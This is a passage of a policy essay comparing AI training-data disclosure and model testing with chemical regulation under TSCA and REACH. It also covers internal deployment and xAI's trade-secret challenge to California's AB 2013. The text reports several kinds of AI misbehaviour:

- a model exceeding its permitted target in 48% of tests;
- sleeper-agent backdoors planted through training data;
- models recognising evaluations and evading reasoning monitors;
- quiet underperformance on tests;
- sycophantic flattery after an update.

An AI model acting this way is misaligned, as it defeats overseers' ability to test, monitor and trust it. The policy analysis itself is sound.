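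However, relying on litigants can discourage candor, because a developer that describes its data openly may give evidence to people who want to sue it. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* notes that companies and public-interest groups commonly cite the threat of lawsuits as a reason for sharing less. Shen and colleagues add that a developer might rationally risk a small AB 2013 penalty to avoid a large copyright claim. A regulator that kept filings confidential would remove some of this incentive to be vague, but it would also keep the evidence from people with a valid claim.

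### Which aims public disclosure serves

Shen and colleagues identify the minimum information needed for each purpose. Several purposes require a way to look up whether the developer trained on a particular document.

| What someone wants to know | Least disclosure that would answer it | Do the EU form or AB 2013 require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the data includes personal information | A general description | Yes, under AB 2013 |
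| Whether it includes their own personal information | A yes-or-no lookup for individual documents | No |
| Whether it includes their copyrighted work | A yes-or-no lookup | No |
| Whether the data represents a population fairly | A large random sample, or the whole dataset | No |
| Whether the developer trained on questions from a test used to evaluate the model | A yes-or-no lookup | No |

Public disclosure is most useful for protecting copyright. Copyright owners know what they are looking for, and many have lawyers and a legal claim. Even a partial list can tell them which developers to approach about a licence. But they would need item-by-item information to prove their case, and they will have little to enforce if courts decide that training on copyrighted work is lawful.

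Disclosure also helps privacy watchdogs, which can open an investigation if a summary shows that a company trained on users' conversations. Individuals gain less, because they can't find out whether the data includes their own records, and they may struggle to find a comparable model trained without personal data.

Public disclosure does least for safety. Someone worried that a model could help build a weapon usually has no legal claim against the developer, and publishing where the dangerous material came from could help the wrong people find it. Disclosure did help researchers find abuse images in LAION-5B, but they had the index itself, and each illegal image was harmful regardless of what a model learned from it. The lookup in the last row of the table would let outside evaluators check whether a developer had trained on the questions in a safety test, which they currently have no reliable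 way to do. A good score means little if the developer trained on the questions.

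## The case for testing models instead of reporting data

Some researchers and policymakers agree that outsiders know too little about AI models but doubt that lists of training data would solve the problem. They would instead have overseers test the finished model or supervise the company that makes it. For example, an overseer can test whether a model is able to break into a computer network by asking it to try.

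### Results instead of ingredients

Testing gives more direct evidence of a model's behaviour than a data report does. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model tested without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for customers, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. A reader could not predict that result from GPT-6 Astra's training-data summary, which names one public dataset.

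Chemical law seems to support this view. TSCA does not require companies to run tests before they file, so in the example of the paint additive, EPA missed a hazard that REACH's compulsory rat study revealed. An AI law modelled on the premanufacture notice would repeat this mistake, so lawmakers should require test results.

The argument is sound but incomplete. REACH requires test results as well as a description of the substance. Toxicologists need to know what a substance is and how people will use it before they can choose the right tests and interpret the results.

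Developers can also object that data reports take a lot of work and give readers little information. The work depends on how much detail is required. A developer can tick a size band in minutes, but tracing every registered book in a large dataset, as the CLEAR Act would require, is a big project. Developers are partly to blame for the lack of information, because they decide how much to write in the open-ended fields, and OpenAI and Anthropic have so far written little.

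The US government already tests some models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, evaluates models that developers submit voluntarily. *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026) describes May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which added to earlier arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

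Supporters of government testing disagree about whether it should be compulsory. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* points out that a company can leave a voluntary scheme at any time, and proposes barring the release of any model that fails its review. The James Madison Institute prefers voluntary testing. It fears that a government with the power to refuse a release might first ask for guardrails against cyber weapons and later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy.

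### Supervising the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should apply to companies instead of individual models. Their sample statute would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. They estimate that five to ten American firms build the most advanced systems.

They begin with the failure of rules based on a model's properties. SB 1047, a California bill, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold. OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before answering, and much of its ability therefore came from computing power used after training.

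A law triggered directly by a model's dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for them, because a developer would take on new duties only by discovering that its model was dangerous. A training-data rule triggered by hazardous content would have the same problem, because a developer that never searched its data could truthfully say it had found nothing.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe risks that no report on a single model would reveal. For example, a developer might have a very capable autonomous agent with no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model with that information. Together, the two could pose serious risks that neither poses alone. Accurate data reports on both models, or separate tests of each, could miss this danger.

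They compare AI to finance and contrast it with drugs. Regulators review drugs one product at a time, because drugs take years to develop and rarely become riskier after they leave the factory. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if the bank's own procedures fail, so regulators supervise the bank itself. TSCA and REACH regulate one substance at a time, much as drug regulators review one drug at a time. If AI is more like banking, the chemical laws are a poor guide for regulating it, whether they require descriptions or tests.

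A company-based law could still require data reports. Ball and Ramakrishnan would, at a minimum, have companies disclose important features of their riskiest activities, including training, though they take no position on how much detail to require. They also concede that a law aimed at the biggest spenders would miss dangerous models from smaller firms if dangerous capabilities spread, and say they have no very good answer. Their rule would not cover a small firm training a modest model on pathogen data, a case where a data report would be especially useful.

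### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), takes the testing approach. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold for "covered frontier models" and decides which models meet it. Developers can ask for that decision while a model is in development. They can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", an early-access group that the government helps to select.

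Unlike TSCA's 90 days, which are a minimum, the order's 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could comply by offering access for a few hours. The period also ends when trusted partners receive the model, which may be some time before the public does.

Under the order, the government sees the model itself, subject to confidentiality and intellectual-property protections. The order doesn't mention training data. Its tests cover only cyber capabilities, so they would not reveal whether a model could help someone grow a pathogen or tended to deceive its users.

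The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and judge models against it, with no outside body to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors and that the government publish its criteria for choosing trusted partners.

The best-documented government interventions came before the testing framework was ready. On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. Adam Conner recounts these events in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De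 Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He considers the scheme voluntary in name only, but accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

These events partly address Third Way's worry that companies can simply leave. After June, a developer had good reason to think refusing a request would harm it. But that pressure depends on officials' discretion, and no statute specifies what a company must show to get its model released.

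The administration completed the framework around 1 August and has kept it secret. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a test of hacking capabilities, as the order envisaged. According to Stan, more than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the document. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages with nearly all of the substance blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). In early November, the administration declined to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

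Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the framework calls for developers to provide anything beyond the model, such as an account of its training data. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, adds that it is unclear which models the framework covers and whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban could obstruct the EU's AI Office, which has its own power to obtain models for testing.

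CAISI, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has also become less independent and less open. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House. An Associated Press investigation published on 8 November found that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). ABC News' version of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reports that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Without published results, nobody outside government can compare its findings with the developers' own.

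### What tests miss

A test only samples a model's behaviour. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each task. The chance that it passes *n* independent tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a standard rule of thumb for the highest failure rate that a perfect score leaves plausible:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of tests

A model that passes all of 1,000 tests could still fail about 0.3% of the time. If customers gave it a million similar tasks a day, it could fail on up to 3,000 of them. The failure rate could be higher if the customers' tasks differ from the tests.

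Some failures occur only under particular conditions, so ordinary sampling will almost never find them. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention "sleeper agent" attacks, in which someone plants text in the training data that makes a model misbehave when a trigger appears after release. If the trigger were a string of eight random letters, there would be about 209 billion possibilities, and a tester who tried a million a day would need more than 500 years to try them all. An overseer who could search the training data might find the planted text, but a summary listing only "Common Crawl" would not help.

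Chemical tests also have the advantage that a chemical has the same properties in a laboratory as in a river, whereas an AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Nolan (2025), in *I think you're testing me*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood that researchers were testing it, and told them it would prefer honesty about what was happening.

Newer models also show signs of knowing when they are being tested. According to the news site Forkast, the safety lab Apollo Research found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The company's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, reports more signs that the model knew it was being tested. In some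 tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to excerpts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026).

A model that recognises a test might still act as it would otherwise. The findings therefore make a good result weaker evidence than it looks, but they do not show that it is false. Testers could discard the samples in which a model recognised the test, but extreme scenarios probably look the most staged, and testers need those most. Researchers also usually detect awareness by reading the model's written reasoning, so they may miss a model that recognises a test without writing it down.

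Evaluation awareness distorts tests of ability less than tests of conduct. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can, whether or not it recognized the test. A low score is less trustworthy, because the model may have refused or held back. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* quotes OpenAI's method for handling refusals, which counts them as successes to get a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. This works when a model openly refuses, but not when it quietly tries less hard. The executive order relies on tests of ability, so evaluation awareness is a smaller problem for it than for a rule based on tests of honesty.

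### Whether overseers need both

Data reports also have gaps. A developer cannot report planted text it doesn't know about, and a list of sources leaves out how the developer processed them.

Whether tests can replace data reports depends on what the overseer wants to know. Testing is the better way to find out whether a model can write working malware, and a list of training data sources adds little. But an overseer also needs to know whether the developer trained the model on tasks very similar to the test, and the test alone cannot show this. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI revised it to clarify which of its alignment tests it had built after training and how one of them related to the training.

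The US government's classified tests reduce the risk of such overlap, since developers can't easily train on questions they haven't seen. But keeping tests secret doesn't help testers decide what else to test. In Hausenloy and colleagues' example, knowing about the purchased virology protocols would lead testers to check the model's biological knowledge, which the NSA's hacking tests would not cover.

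Reports and tests compete for staff time. An overseer with few staff would probably learn more about immediate dangers from a week testing the model than from a week reading a data summary as vague as the published ones. But a short confidential account of the data would take much less time to read. The order already promises developers confidentiality, so agencies could ask them to submit a few pages with each model, listing the specialised datasets they bought, the earlier models that generated synthetic data, and any training tasks that resembled public safety tests.

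## What counts as new and when notice is due

Whether developers have to submit a data report or the model itself, the law must specify which models it covers and when the filing is due. Chemical regulators have dealt with both questions for decades, and many gaps in their laws come from how they answered them.

### Chemicals already on the market

EPA needed a list of existing chemicals before it could identify new ones. Between January and May 1978, companies reported the substances that had been in commerce since January 1975. EPA published the second version of the resulting TSCA Inventory in 1982, with about 62,000 entries. EPA added them without considering whether they were hazardous.

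GAO found that by 2005 EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of these 62,000 chemicals and had reviewed about 2% internally. A 1998 EPA study looked for public data on 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported in quantities above a million pounds a year. Only 7% had results for all six basic measures of toxicity and environmental behaviour, and 43% had none.

The original TSCA also made old chemicals harder to restrict than new ones. EPA's *New Chemicals and Existing Chemicals* explains that the agency could control a new chemical that "may" present an unreasonable risk, using data on similar substances. For an existing chemical, it had to show that the risk "will" occur, which required conclusive data on that chemical. A company with a safer substitute could therefore face restrictions while competitors kept selling the more toxic original. Buyers could also mistake the lack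 of restrictions on an old chemical for evidence of safety. Bergeson and Engler add that manufacturers treated the exemption as approval and built supply chains around it for decades.

The 2016 amendments required EPA to find out which listed chemicals companies still used. Fewer than half of the more than 86,000 on the list were in use. EPA reports that the 32,898 active chemicals with public identities make up more than 80% of those in commerce, which implies a total of at most about 41,000.

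REACH set registration deadlines for existing chemicals instead of exempting them permanently. Companies making 1,000 tonnes or more a year had to register by 2010, and those making between one and 100 tonnes by 2018. The process took a decade, but by the end existing and new chemicals faced the same data requirements.

### Known chemicals, new uses

Once EPA has reviewed a new chemical, the company generally doesn't have to file again if its uses or volumes change. EPA can require another notice for a particular chemical by issuing a significant new use rule, which designates certain uses as new. Any company planning one of those uses must notify EPA at least 90 days in advance. In deciding which uses to designate, EPA considers the expected volume, how the use would change people's exposure, and how companies would make and dispose of the chemical. In 2003, for example, EPA required notice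 for any use of one benzenesulfonic acid salt that the original premanufacture notice had not described.

According to EPA's *Actions under TSCA Section 5*, these rules can also apply to a chemical that the agency finds unlikely to present an unreasonable risk as the company plans to use it. EPA may still require notice before anyone uses the chemical in a way that raises more concern.

The weakness is that EPA has to write the rule first. GAO counted such rules for about 570 of the 32,000 new chemicals that companies had submitted by 2005, or less than 2%. The number of chemicals covered had passed 2,800 by 2022, according to EPA's *Significant New Uses of Chemical Substances* (2022). In January 2024, EPA used the same power to bar companies from resuming production of 329 dormant PFAS without a review, which closed a small part of the gap left by the original Inventory.

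### Small quantities and research

The low-volume exemption is based on the assumption that small amounts pose little risk. That is a poor assumption for chemicals that persist in the environment, such as the hundreds of PFAS that EPA had exempted by 2021.

Even after Congress required a finding on every full notice in 2016, a company applying for a low-volume exemption could still start production by default if EPA had taken no action after 30 days. Since January 2025, EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) has required companies to wait for EPA's approval and has excluded PFAS and certain other persistent, toxic chemicals from the exemption.

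But the rule applies to new applications, and EPA has struggled to undo exemptions it already granted. EPA (2021) says a 2016 outreach effort persuaded companies to give up more than half of the 82 exemptions it targeted. A larger campaign began in 2021. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an advocacy group, reported that after 11 months companies had withdrawn fewer than 3% of their PFAS exemptions because keeping them had no consequences.

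EPA knows even less about chemicals made for research. A company needs no permission to make small quantities of a new chemical solely for research and development. According to EPA's *Research and Development Exemption for New Chemical Review under TSCA*, the company may charge other researchers for the chemical but may not distribute it to consumers, and it must prove that it qualifies for the exemption if EPA asks. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemption for research and development* (2024), a technically qualified person must use the chemical or directly supervise its use. These conditions limit who comes into contact with the chemical, but EPA has no list of the chemicals made under the exemption.

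Under REACH, by contrast, a company can make a substance for product and process research for five years without registering it, in whatever quantity the research requires. It must first tell ECHA what the substance is, how much it expects to make and which customers will receive it, and can usually start two weeks later. ECHA can set conditions, for example that only the listed customers' staff may handle the substance, and can extend the exemption. The exemption delays safety tests by years, even for a pilot plant making hundreds of tonnes, but ECHA at least knows that the substance exists and who has it.

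### Older AI models

AI laws have not so far permanently exempted existing models. California's AB 2013 covers systems released since 2022, and the EU gives providers of older models until August 2027 to publish their training data summaries. REACH also set deadlines for existing chemicals, but it required companies to produce missing data, while the EU lets AI developers leave gaps if they explain them.

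The law firm Perkins Coie warns in *AB 2013 New California AI Law Mandates Disclosure GenAI Training Data* that developers may struggle to describe data they did not keep or document. Developers can also comply without separating old models from new ones. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, notes that OpenAI's California disclosure groups data across its systems into broad sources and dates the start of collection to around 2018. A reader can't tell from this which data went into which model.

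Exempting old models would do less lasting damage than exempting old chemicals, because companies usually replace the models they host within a few years. The exceptions are models with public weights, which anyone can keep using, and models that generated training data for their successors. A law that exempted old models would still need to require developers to describe the data behind any model they used to generate training data.

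### Fine-tuning and silent updates

Under TSCA, a small change to a molecule usually makes it a new chemical. By the same principle, any change to an AI model's weights would create a new model, and developers would have to file notices constantly. Lawmakers have instead tried to define how much a model must change to count as new.

California's test of material change targets the right thing, but the developer decides whether an update meets it. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines instead suggest a numerical threshold, under which a company that modifies someone else's model should count as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The company then has to document only its modification. When the original developer trains its own model further, the guidelines treat the result as the same model.

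The one-third threshold is very high. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, note that the AI Office expected it to cover very few downstream developers. They also explain that fine-tuning can increase risk by making a model more capable or by removing its safeguards, and that the latter can take almost no computing power. In a 2023 experiment they cite, Qi and colleagues undid much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents.

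Williams and colleagues are cautious about regulating everyone who fine-tunes a model, because there are many such developers and they often know too little about the original model to assess their changes. The original developer can't foresee every modification either. Williams and colleagues expect that rules will have to make original developers guard against dangerous modifications, and they would impose direct duties on those who fine-tune only if needed. If the weights are public, however, the original developer has little control over later modifications.

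Developers also change their own models without announcing a new version. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model flatter users excessively. OpenAI said one likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A notice threshold based on computing power would not have covered this new feedback data, even though the update affected a model that hundreds of millions of people used.

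TSCA's rules on significant new uses suggest a better test. A developer would describe the types of data, the safeguards and the intended access in its first notice, and file again before going outside that description. Adding a collection of pathogen research or removing a refusal filter would require a new notice, but correcting the model's grammar would not. The regulator would have to decide in advance which changes mattered, and EPA's record suggests that general categories would work better than a separate rule for each model.

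### Models used only inside the developer

Most of these triggers depend on release, but developers use models before then. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this internal deployment, where only the organisation that built a system can use it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* gives more recent examples, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

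Internal use became a more pressing issue in 2026. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If a company did so, it would never have to file a notice required only before release. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

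Stix and colleagues predicted in 2025 that companies might release less for competitive reasons, since a model that speeds up AI research is more valuable to a company if its rivals can't use it. They also warned that a model with hidden goals could gain influence over its successors if the company let it help build them.

It is unsettled whether AI laws cover a developer's internal use of a model. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* treats this as an open question under the EU act, partly because the act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that "deploy" could usually be read to cover more than public or commercial release. California's SB 53, a 2025 safety law, explicitly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send summaries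 to the state's emergency office, by default every three months. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and does not require developers to describe the training data. The CLEAR Act would cover commercial use inside a company, but only for copyright purposes.

Lawmakers should not copy TSCA's research exemption for AI. It covers research on the new chemical "or another substance", including research to develop a product. An AI exemption with the same wording would cover a developer that used an untested model to build the next one, which is the use that worries Stix and colleagues most. The chemical exemption is tolerable because the quantities are small and the substance stays with trained staff, whereas an AI developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once and connect them to the internet.

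### One model under competing triggers

Suppose a developer trains a base model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and finishes on 1 February. Its engineers use the model to write code and run experiments until 1 August, when the developer publishes the weights and launches a chatbot. In September, a small company fine-tunes the model on 20,000 private laboratory protocols, using 10²¹ operations, and sells the result to the public as a biology assistant. The same month, the first developer updates its chatbot using customers' ratings.

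| Trigger | Base model | Fine-tuned version | Monthly update |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notice based on computing power | Within two weeks of learning that training will pass 10²⁵ operations | None | None |
| EU public summary | By 1 August | None | Revision within six months, or sooner if the change is significant |
| California's AB 2013 | Before 1 August | Before sale, if the change is material | Before launch, if the change is material |
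| A rule that treats any changed model as new | Yes | Yes | Yes, every month |
| A rule based on significant new uses | Yes | Yes, if the rule lists biological data | Only if the update goes outside the original notice |

The fine-tuned version is probably the most worrying of the three, but the EU requires nothing from the small company because its modification would have needed 10,000 times more computing power to reach the threshold of one third of the original model's. AB 2013 probably covers the fine-tuned version, though the company could describe the protocols in a few general words. A rule that treated every changed model as new would also cover it, but its notice would be easy to miss among those for monthly updates.

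None of these triggers requires a description of the training data while the engineers are using the base model, from February to August. The EU's notice would arrive before then but wouldn't describe the data, and SB 53 doesn't apply because the model is below its threshold.

### Before training, internal use or release

If the example developer had to give 90 days' notice before release, it would file by 3 May. The training data would be complete by then, but the developer's engineers would already have been using the model for three months. If it had to give 90 days' notice before internal use, it would file by 3 November, while training was still under way and some of the data did not yet exist. A notice filed before training would mostly describe the data the developer planned to use.

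An early plan is most useful when the developer intends to include hazardous data. A company that has bought a collection of virology protocols knows before training starts that the data is hazardous, and can easily leave it out. A regulator could therefore require a short notice before training for a few listed kinds of data and ignore ordinary web text at that stage.

For the most capable models, the main notice should probably come before internal use. By then, the developer can describe most of the data accurately, and the notice would also cover models that never reach the public. A 90-day wait would be hard to justify, because each model would sit idle while competitors continued. REACH's research procedure is a better guide. The developer would file a brief account of the data and of who will have access, wait two weeks, accept any conditions the regulator set, and complete the filing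 before release.

It is hard to say when internal use begins. Anthropic gave staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 for provisional use while it was still training the model, so internal use had no single start date. The law could exempt testing in isolation and require notice once staff outside the testing team can use the model, or once the company uses it to write production code or train another model. As under TSCA's research exemption, a developer would have to be able to prove that it was only testing.

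## Trade secrets and confidentiality claims

Lawmakers who require a filing must also decide who may read it. Chemical companies have sent EPA their formulas, production plans and customers' names since 1979, and Congress rewrote TSCA's secrecy rules in 2016 after years of complaints that companies were hiding too much. AI developers object to disclosure for much the same reasons, and xAI is suing in federal court to block California's AB 2013.

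### Secrecy under TSCA before 2016

Section 14 of TSCA lets a company claim information as confidential business information (CBI), which EPA must then withhold from the public. Before 2016, a company could usually make a claim without justifying it. EPA officials told GAO that about 95% of premanufacture notices contained at least one claim. That figure doesn't measure how much companies hid, since a notice counted even if the only secret was a customer's name. But many companies also hid the chemical's name, so the public couldn't tell what EPA had reviewed.

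EPA could reject a claim that didn't meet the legal criteria, but it lacked the resources to challenge many. It questioned about 14 submissions a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of the claims it questioned. EPA presumably picked the weakest claims, so the rest may have been more justified, but a company risked very little by making a doubtful claim.

EPA could share confidential information with federal officials and contractors, but generally not with state regulators or foreign governments. State agencies told GAO they wanted the information for emergency planning, so that fire crews would know which highly toxic substances a plant held. By 2005, chemical companies had expressed interest in letting other organisations use the information under suitable safeguards.

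The same rule would cause more trouble for AI, because more governments oversee the same few models. A federal office might know that a developer had trained a model on pathogen research, while California's attorney general, the EU's AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute did not.

### What Congress changed

A company making a claim must now state that it has kept the information secret, that disclosure would probably cause it substantial competitive harm, and that competitors couldn't readily discover the information by reverse engineering. It must also justify most claims when it files them, though Congress exempted several kinds of information, including manufacturing processes, exact production volumes and the names of customers and suppliers.

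EPA must review, within 90 days, every claim to hide the identity of a chemical already on sale and at least a quarter of the other claims that need a justification. These reviews take a lot of staff time, but companies can no longer assume that their claims will go unchecked.

Most confidentiality claims under TSCA expire after ten years unless the company shows that it still needs them. EPA can renew a claim for up to ten more years, as many times as the company can justify it. The first claims under the amended law reached the ten-year limit on 22 June 2026. Companies replace AI models much sooner than that, so a limit of two or three years would be more useful for training data. Developers could renew claims for sources they still use, such as an exclusive archive licensed for each new model.

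EPA may now share confidential information with state, local and tribal governments that need it to carry out their laws and agree to protect it. Doctors and emergency responders can get it too. Foreign governments are still not among the permitted recipients.

The changes have reduced secrecy without ending it, and EPA still withholds the names of thousands of chemicals in commerce.

### A generic name for a dataset

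A company that keeps a chemical's identity secret must supply a public generic name. Under the 2016 amendments to TSCA, the name must describe the structure as specifically as practicable while hiding only the features the company needs to protect. For example, a company might list 4-chloro-2-ethylphenol as a "chloro-alkylphenol". Competitors couldn't tell where the chlorine is or how long the carbon chain is, but a toxicologist could see that the substance is a chlorinated phenol and look up the effects of related chemicals.

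A generic name for a dataset would need to keep the information that helps an overseer judge risk, which probably includes the subject, the type of document, the amount, who wrote it and the stage of training at which the developer used it. The developer could hide the supplier and the title. For example, a public entry might read "20,000 licensed laboratory protocols in virology, written by professional scientists, used in fine-tuning", and the regulator would receive the same entry with the supplier's name. A vaguer entry, such as "licensed scientific text", would hide much more than the developer needed to protect.

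Generic names work less well for datasets than for chemicals, because a dataset's subject can be the secret. A chemist who reads "chloro-alkylphenol" still has to find the right molecule, but a rival who reads "private collection of legal briefs" can start buying legal briefs immediately. According to Popular AI, xAI argues in its appeal that rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial account of its sources. A regulator could require specific names only for a few hazardous subjects and accept broad names for everything else.

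EPA also gives each chemical whose identity is secret a unique number and uses it in every public document about that chemical. If training datasets had such numbers, two developers that bought the same collection would list the same number. If someone found abuse images or planted text in the collection, the regulator could announce its number, and anyone could see which models were affected. The match would be imperfect because developers filter the same material differently. A company would also learn which rivals had bought the same datasets.

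### How REACH divides public from protected information

REACH settles many of these questions in advance by sorting information into categories. GAO found that REACH generally gives the public more access to information than TSCA does. The last column of the table lists what each category might contain if a law treated training data the same way.

| Treatment under REACH | Chemical information | Possible training-data equivalent |
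|---|---|---|
| Public | Names of most hazardous substances, hazard classifications, the result of each toxicity study, guidance on safe use | Subjects of hazardous datasets, results of safety tests, results of searches for illegal material |
| Public unless ECHA accepts a reason for secrecy | Purity, total tonnage band, summaries of studies | Size of each dataset, filtering methods, full test reports |
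| Normally protected | Full composition of mixtures, exact tonnage, precise uses, links between suppliers and customers | Exact proportions of each source, suppliers' names |

Companies pay a fee when they ask ECHA to withhold an item in the middle category, and they have to explain the harm that publication could do. The fee discourages the routine claims that were common in TSCA notices. ECHA can release normally protected information when urgent action is essential to protect health, safety or the environment.

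The names of hazardous substances are harder to keep secret than those of harmless ones. That principle needs some adjustment for AI, because people who work with a dangerous solvent are safer if they know its name, but publishing the title and seller of a collection of pathogen protocols could help someone misuse it. The regulator could publish the collection's subject and keep its title confidential.

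### Whether developers could keep safety results secret

TSCA has never protected health and safety studies from disclosure, although EPA must withhold any part that would reveal a manufacturing process. For years companies weakened this rule by claiming the chemical's name as confidential, so a reader might learn only that an unnamed substance had caused tumours in rats. In 2010, EPA announced that it would generally reject such claims when the name was already on the public Inventory.

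The rule that makes safety studies public applies only to studies that exist. GAO reported in 2009 that about 15% of premanufacture notices included any health or safety test data. If tests are optional and their results are public, a company that doubts its chemical is safe has a reason not to test it. The rule suits REACH better, because REACH requires companies to run the tests.

Lawmakers could apply a similar rule to AI models. Safety test scores describe how a finished model behaves, which competitors can usually measure by buying access. A developer therefore has a weak claim to secrecy over how often its model deceives users or helps with a weapons question, but a stronger one over its training methods. The prompts that testers used to extract dangerous answers should also stay private, though for safety rather than competitive reasons.

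Confidentiality claims are harder to judge for models that a company uses only internally. Nobody outside can test these models, so rivals might learn from a published score how far the company has progressed. A regulator could receive the results immediately and publish them when the company releases the model, or after a fixed period if it never does.

Recent state laws leave developers more discretion. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026), a commentary on the case, notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require developers to disclose how they reduce catastrophic risks, both exempt trade secrets. Hattingh thinks this makes the laws easier to defend in court but creates new problems. One likely problem is that developers initially decide what counts as a secret, as chemical companies did before 2016. TSCA's distinction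 between a safety result and a manufacturing process would leave developers less room to decide this themselves.

### Fixed protection in the EU form

The EU's training-data summary has no procedure for claiming confidentiality. Under the AI Act's recitals, the summary should be broad in scope but not technically detailed, and should take account of trade secrets. The European Commission built that compromise into the form by using wide size bands and general descriptions.

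This spares the AI Office from reviewing thousands of claims and prevents a provider from redacting its list of websites by calling it secret. But the form treats every private dataset alike, so a provider never has to explain why a particular one needs protection. Nor does the provider ever have to add detail once the information has lost its commercial value.

Under the AI Act, officials must protect trade secrets in the technical documentation that the AI Office can request, keep the documentation secure, and delete it when they no longer need it. Deletion limits what a hacker could steal, but it makes the documentation less useful as a record. EPA's old GenX filings, for example, were useful years later only because the agency had kept them.

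### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

AB 2013 has no procedure for claiming confidentiality and makes no allowance for trade secrets. xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The next day it published a short summary that, it says, reveals no trade secrets, but it fears that California will demand more. xAI sets out its arguments most fully in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), where it asked the court to suspend enforcement against the company while the case continued.

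The takings claim rests on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation. xAI argues that the sources and sizes of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them are trade secrets, and that publishing them would destroy this property. As an example, it says that most developers might get legal data from court websites, but one that also used a less obvious source would have an advantage until its rivals learned of it.

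xAI argues that this is a "per se" taking, meaning that the state appropriates the property outright and owes compensation whatever its reasons. Failing that, it argues that this is a regulatory taking, which courts assess by weighing the economic damage, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. On expectations, xAI says it began investing in early 2023, before legislators introduced the bill in January 2024.

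Hattingh knows of no successful per se claim over trade secrets, and he doubts that a high-level summary would reveal any. A developer with a clever new way of filtering data could say that it filters its data but not how. However, Hattingh accepts that this information is less obviously valuable to the public than a list of food ingredients.

The speech claim relies on the First Amendment, which protects a right not to speak as well as a right to speak. xAI argues that AB 2013 dictates the content of its speech, so the court should apply strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that a rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. It also argues that the exemptions for security, aircraft and defence systems favour some viewpoints over others, an argument the legal research group LawAI finds weak. xAI's more practical objection is that customers want to know how well a model works,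 and that test reports show this better than a description of its data.

xAI claims that AB 2013 is too vague for developers to tell what it requires. The law does not define "dataset" or "data point", and xAI says it cannot know whether a summary should be 100 words or 100 pages long.

### The March 2026 ruling and the appeal

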